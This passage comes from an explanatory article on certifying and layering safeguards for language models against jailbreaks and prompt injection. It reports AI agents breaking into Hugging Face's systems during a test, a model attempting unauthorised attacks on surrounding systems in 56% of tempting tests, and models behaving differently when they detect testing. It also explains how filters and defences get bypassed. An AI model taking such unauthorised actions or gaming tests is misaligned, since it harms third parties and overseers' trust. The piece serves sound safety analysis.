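A developer could avoid the theorem's limit by using a filter as powerful as the model, though this might roughly double the cost. Ball and colleagues doubt that this makes sense, because anyone with such a filter could use it instead of the untrusted model. They raise this objection against a 2025 proposal by Bengio and colleagues to guard AI agents with a "Scientist AI", a system that explains the world without pursuing goals. The objection may be too hasty, because a system that only makes predictions could be easier to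 trust than one that acts, and people may still want an agent to act.

Probes that read the main model's activations also fall outside the theorem, at least in part, because they have some access to its internals. The proof therefore doesn't rule them out, but this doesn't show that they work.

Ball and colleagues also prove that even a filter that runs for longer than the model can fail if the model shares a secret key with the attacker. Output filters, which read the answer as well as the prompt, can also fail despite running for longer than the model when the harm in an answer is very hard to recognise. Their example is a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain kinds of clients. The result for output filters doesn't apply to answers that are easy to recognise as harmful, such as a plain recipe for a bomb.

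In 2026 Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published a proof that no finite set of guardrails is robust against every adversarial prompt. It builds on Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which show that no finite set of rules can settle every mathematical question. NIST notes in *Mathematical Proof Supports Transition to a Continuous-Monitor-and-Update Security Model* that Vassilev's result gives attackers no method for finding such prompts. A developer who knows that a successful prompt exists still doesn't know how hard it is to find. That difficulty matters most for Vassilev's advice, which is to search for weaknesses and update the guardrails continually until finding a new exploit costs more than attackers can spend.

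### What developers report in 2026

A system card is a developer's report on a new model's abilities and safety tests. The card for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, reports two kinds of jailbreak tests, both run without the additional classifiers that protect the model in use.

One test uses a fixed set of adversarial prompts about biology, violence and cybersecurity. Other AI models wrote the prompts, and half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI hadn't used to produce training data. The results are refusal rates with 95% confidence intervals. Like the statistical bounds on random prompts, these intervals describe only an average over the kind of prompts tested.

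In the other test, attackers converse with the model and adapt to its answers. For a budget of n attempts, OpenAI counts the model as successful only if it gives no harmful help in any of them. This is stricter than an average, but it still covers only the attempts these attackers made.

OpenAI found that Astra refused 91.5% of requests on a separate set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, up from 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also resisted 99.79% of indirect prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that an agent reads. Its predecessor resisted 96.23%, so the failure rate fell about 18-fold. But if each attempt had an independent 0.21% chance of success, an attacker would still have an even chance of succeeding at least once in 330 attempts.

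Anthropic relies on similar evidence. Before it launched Fable 5, its own teams, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and several private organisations spent thousands of hours attacking the model's safeguards. Anthropic reports that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour. This is good evidence that such jailbreaks are hard to find, but failed attacks give only an upper bound on robustness.

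Neither the jailbreak section of the Astra card nor Anthropic's posts on redeploying Fable 5 and its cyber safeguards contain a certificate. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully robust to jailbreaks. It combines several imperfect safeguards and adds a "safety margin" by having its classifiers deliberately block some requests that are probably harmless. An attacker who gets slightly past the classifiers may then succeed only with those requests. The margin resembles a certified radius, except that Anthropic doesn't prove how far an attacker can get.

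The record of defences without proofs is a reason for caution. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports bypassing 12 recent defences, most with attack success rates above 90%. The original papers had reported rates near zero for most of the 12.

### Wrong goals and Guaranteed Safe AI

A model can also cause harm when nobody attacks it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while working on a cybersecurity test. An input filter doesn't protect against this if the prompt is ordinary, because "safe" is the correct label for it. A certificate that small changes to the prompt don't alter the agent's behaviour wouldn't help either, because it could also hold for an agent that takes the same unauthorised action every time.

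OpenAI tested for unauthorised actions using simulated tasks that tempted models to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the assigned problem. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of the tests, and Astra in none. With enough randomly drawn tasks, results like these could give a statistical bound on the rate of unauthorised actions, but a model that can tell when it is being tested may behave differently in use. The Astra card lists such awareness as a limitation of its alignment tests and says that observing no failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

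Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues proposed a far more ambitious kind of certificate in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). Their framework needs a world model, which describes mathematically how an AI system's actions affect the world, and a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects. A verifier must then prove that the system meets the specification according to the world model. Such a proof could cover wrong goals as well as jailbreaks, because it would limit the effects of the system's actions regardless of why the system took them.

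However, the guarantee would be only as good as the world model and the specification. For a general chatbot, the world model would have to predict what people do with the answers, and the specification would have to define harm, which Rando and colleagues believe has no formal definition. The specification would then match real harm only imperfectly, as a filter's labels do.

The approach looks more promising for narrow properties of the software around a model. For example, a developer might prove that an agent's sandbox (the closed environment in which it runs) never sends data to an unapproved address. The proof wouldn't have to analyze the neural network, so the model's size wouldn't matter. But it would have to cover the sandbox exactly as it runs, because Astra can find previously unknown flaws in well-protected systems. Even then, the agent could misuse an approved address.

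### Distances based on meaning

Counting changed tokens is a poor way to describe what attackers do. A distance based on meaning could include paraphrases of a harmful request in the perturbation set and exclude similarly worded requests for something else.

Researchers have certified image classifiers against some meaningful changes, such as changes in brightness. A brightness change depends on a single number, so a verifier can add noise to that number and calculate how likely each altered image is. Linyi Li, who co-wrote the *SoK* survey, presented this kind of smoothing in a 2025 talk, *Certified Trustworthiness in the Era of Large Language Models*. Paraphrases don't depend on a number as brightness changes do. For language models, Li promised only preliminary results and a discussion of how certified methods might scale in the talk's abstract.

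An embedding model could measure how close two texts are in meaning, but the certificate would depend on that model's accuracy. An attacker could look for a harmful paraphrase that the embedding model wrongly places far from the original, and the certificate wouldn't cover it. Listing the permitted rewrites, as certificates for synonyms do, avoids this problem but leaves out every rewrite that isn't on the list.

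### Certificates as one layer among several

The more modest case for certificates is that they can be one safeguard among several. Safeguards complement each other only if they fail on different prompts. If two filters each miss 5% of harmful requests, together they miss 0.25% if their errors are independent, but 5% if they miss the same ones. Attackers will look for requests that both miss. Certified protection against suffixes holds even if the attacker knows exactly how it works. But it may not make attacks much harder, because attackers can already use role-play, rewording and long conversations.

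Cullen and colleagues accept that an incomplete certificate can improve security. But they fear that the word "guarantee" will lead people to neglect other protections, which would make certificates "security theater". They also warn that an attacker who can see the certificates learns where not to search, and recommend showing them only to people with trusted access to the model.

These risks depend largely on how developers use and describe certificates. An operator who reads that a filter is "certified robust" may well drop other safeguards. The risk is smaller if the developer explains that the certificate covers suffixes of up to 20 tokens on requests that the filter already recognises.

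Cullen and colleagues also want researchers to compare the resources that different methods require and to develop shared, open code, with careful checks of both the code and the proofs. They want to follow the example of OpenDP, a project that does this for privacy guarantees. Such checks might have caught the mistaken condition in Cheng and colleagues' certificate for chat prompts.
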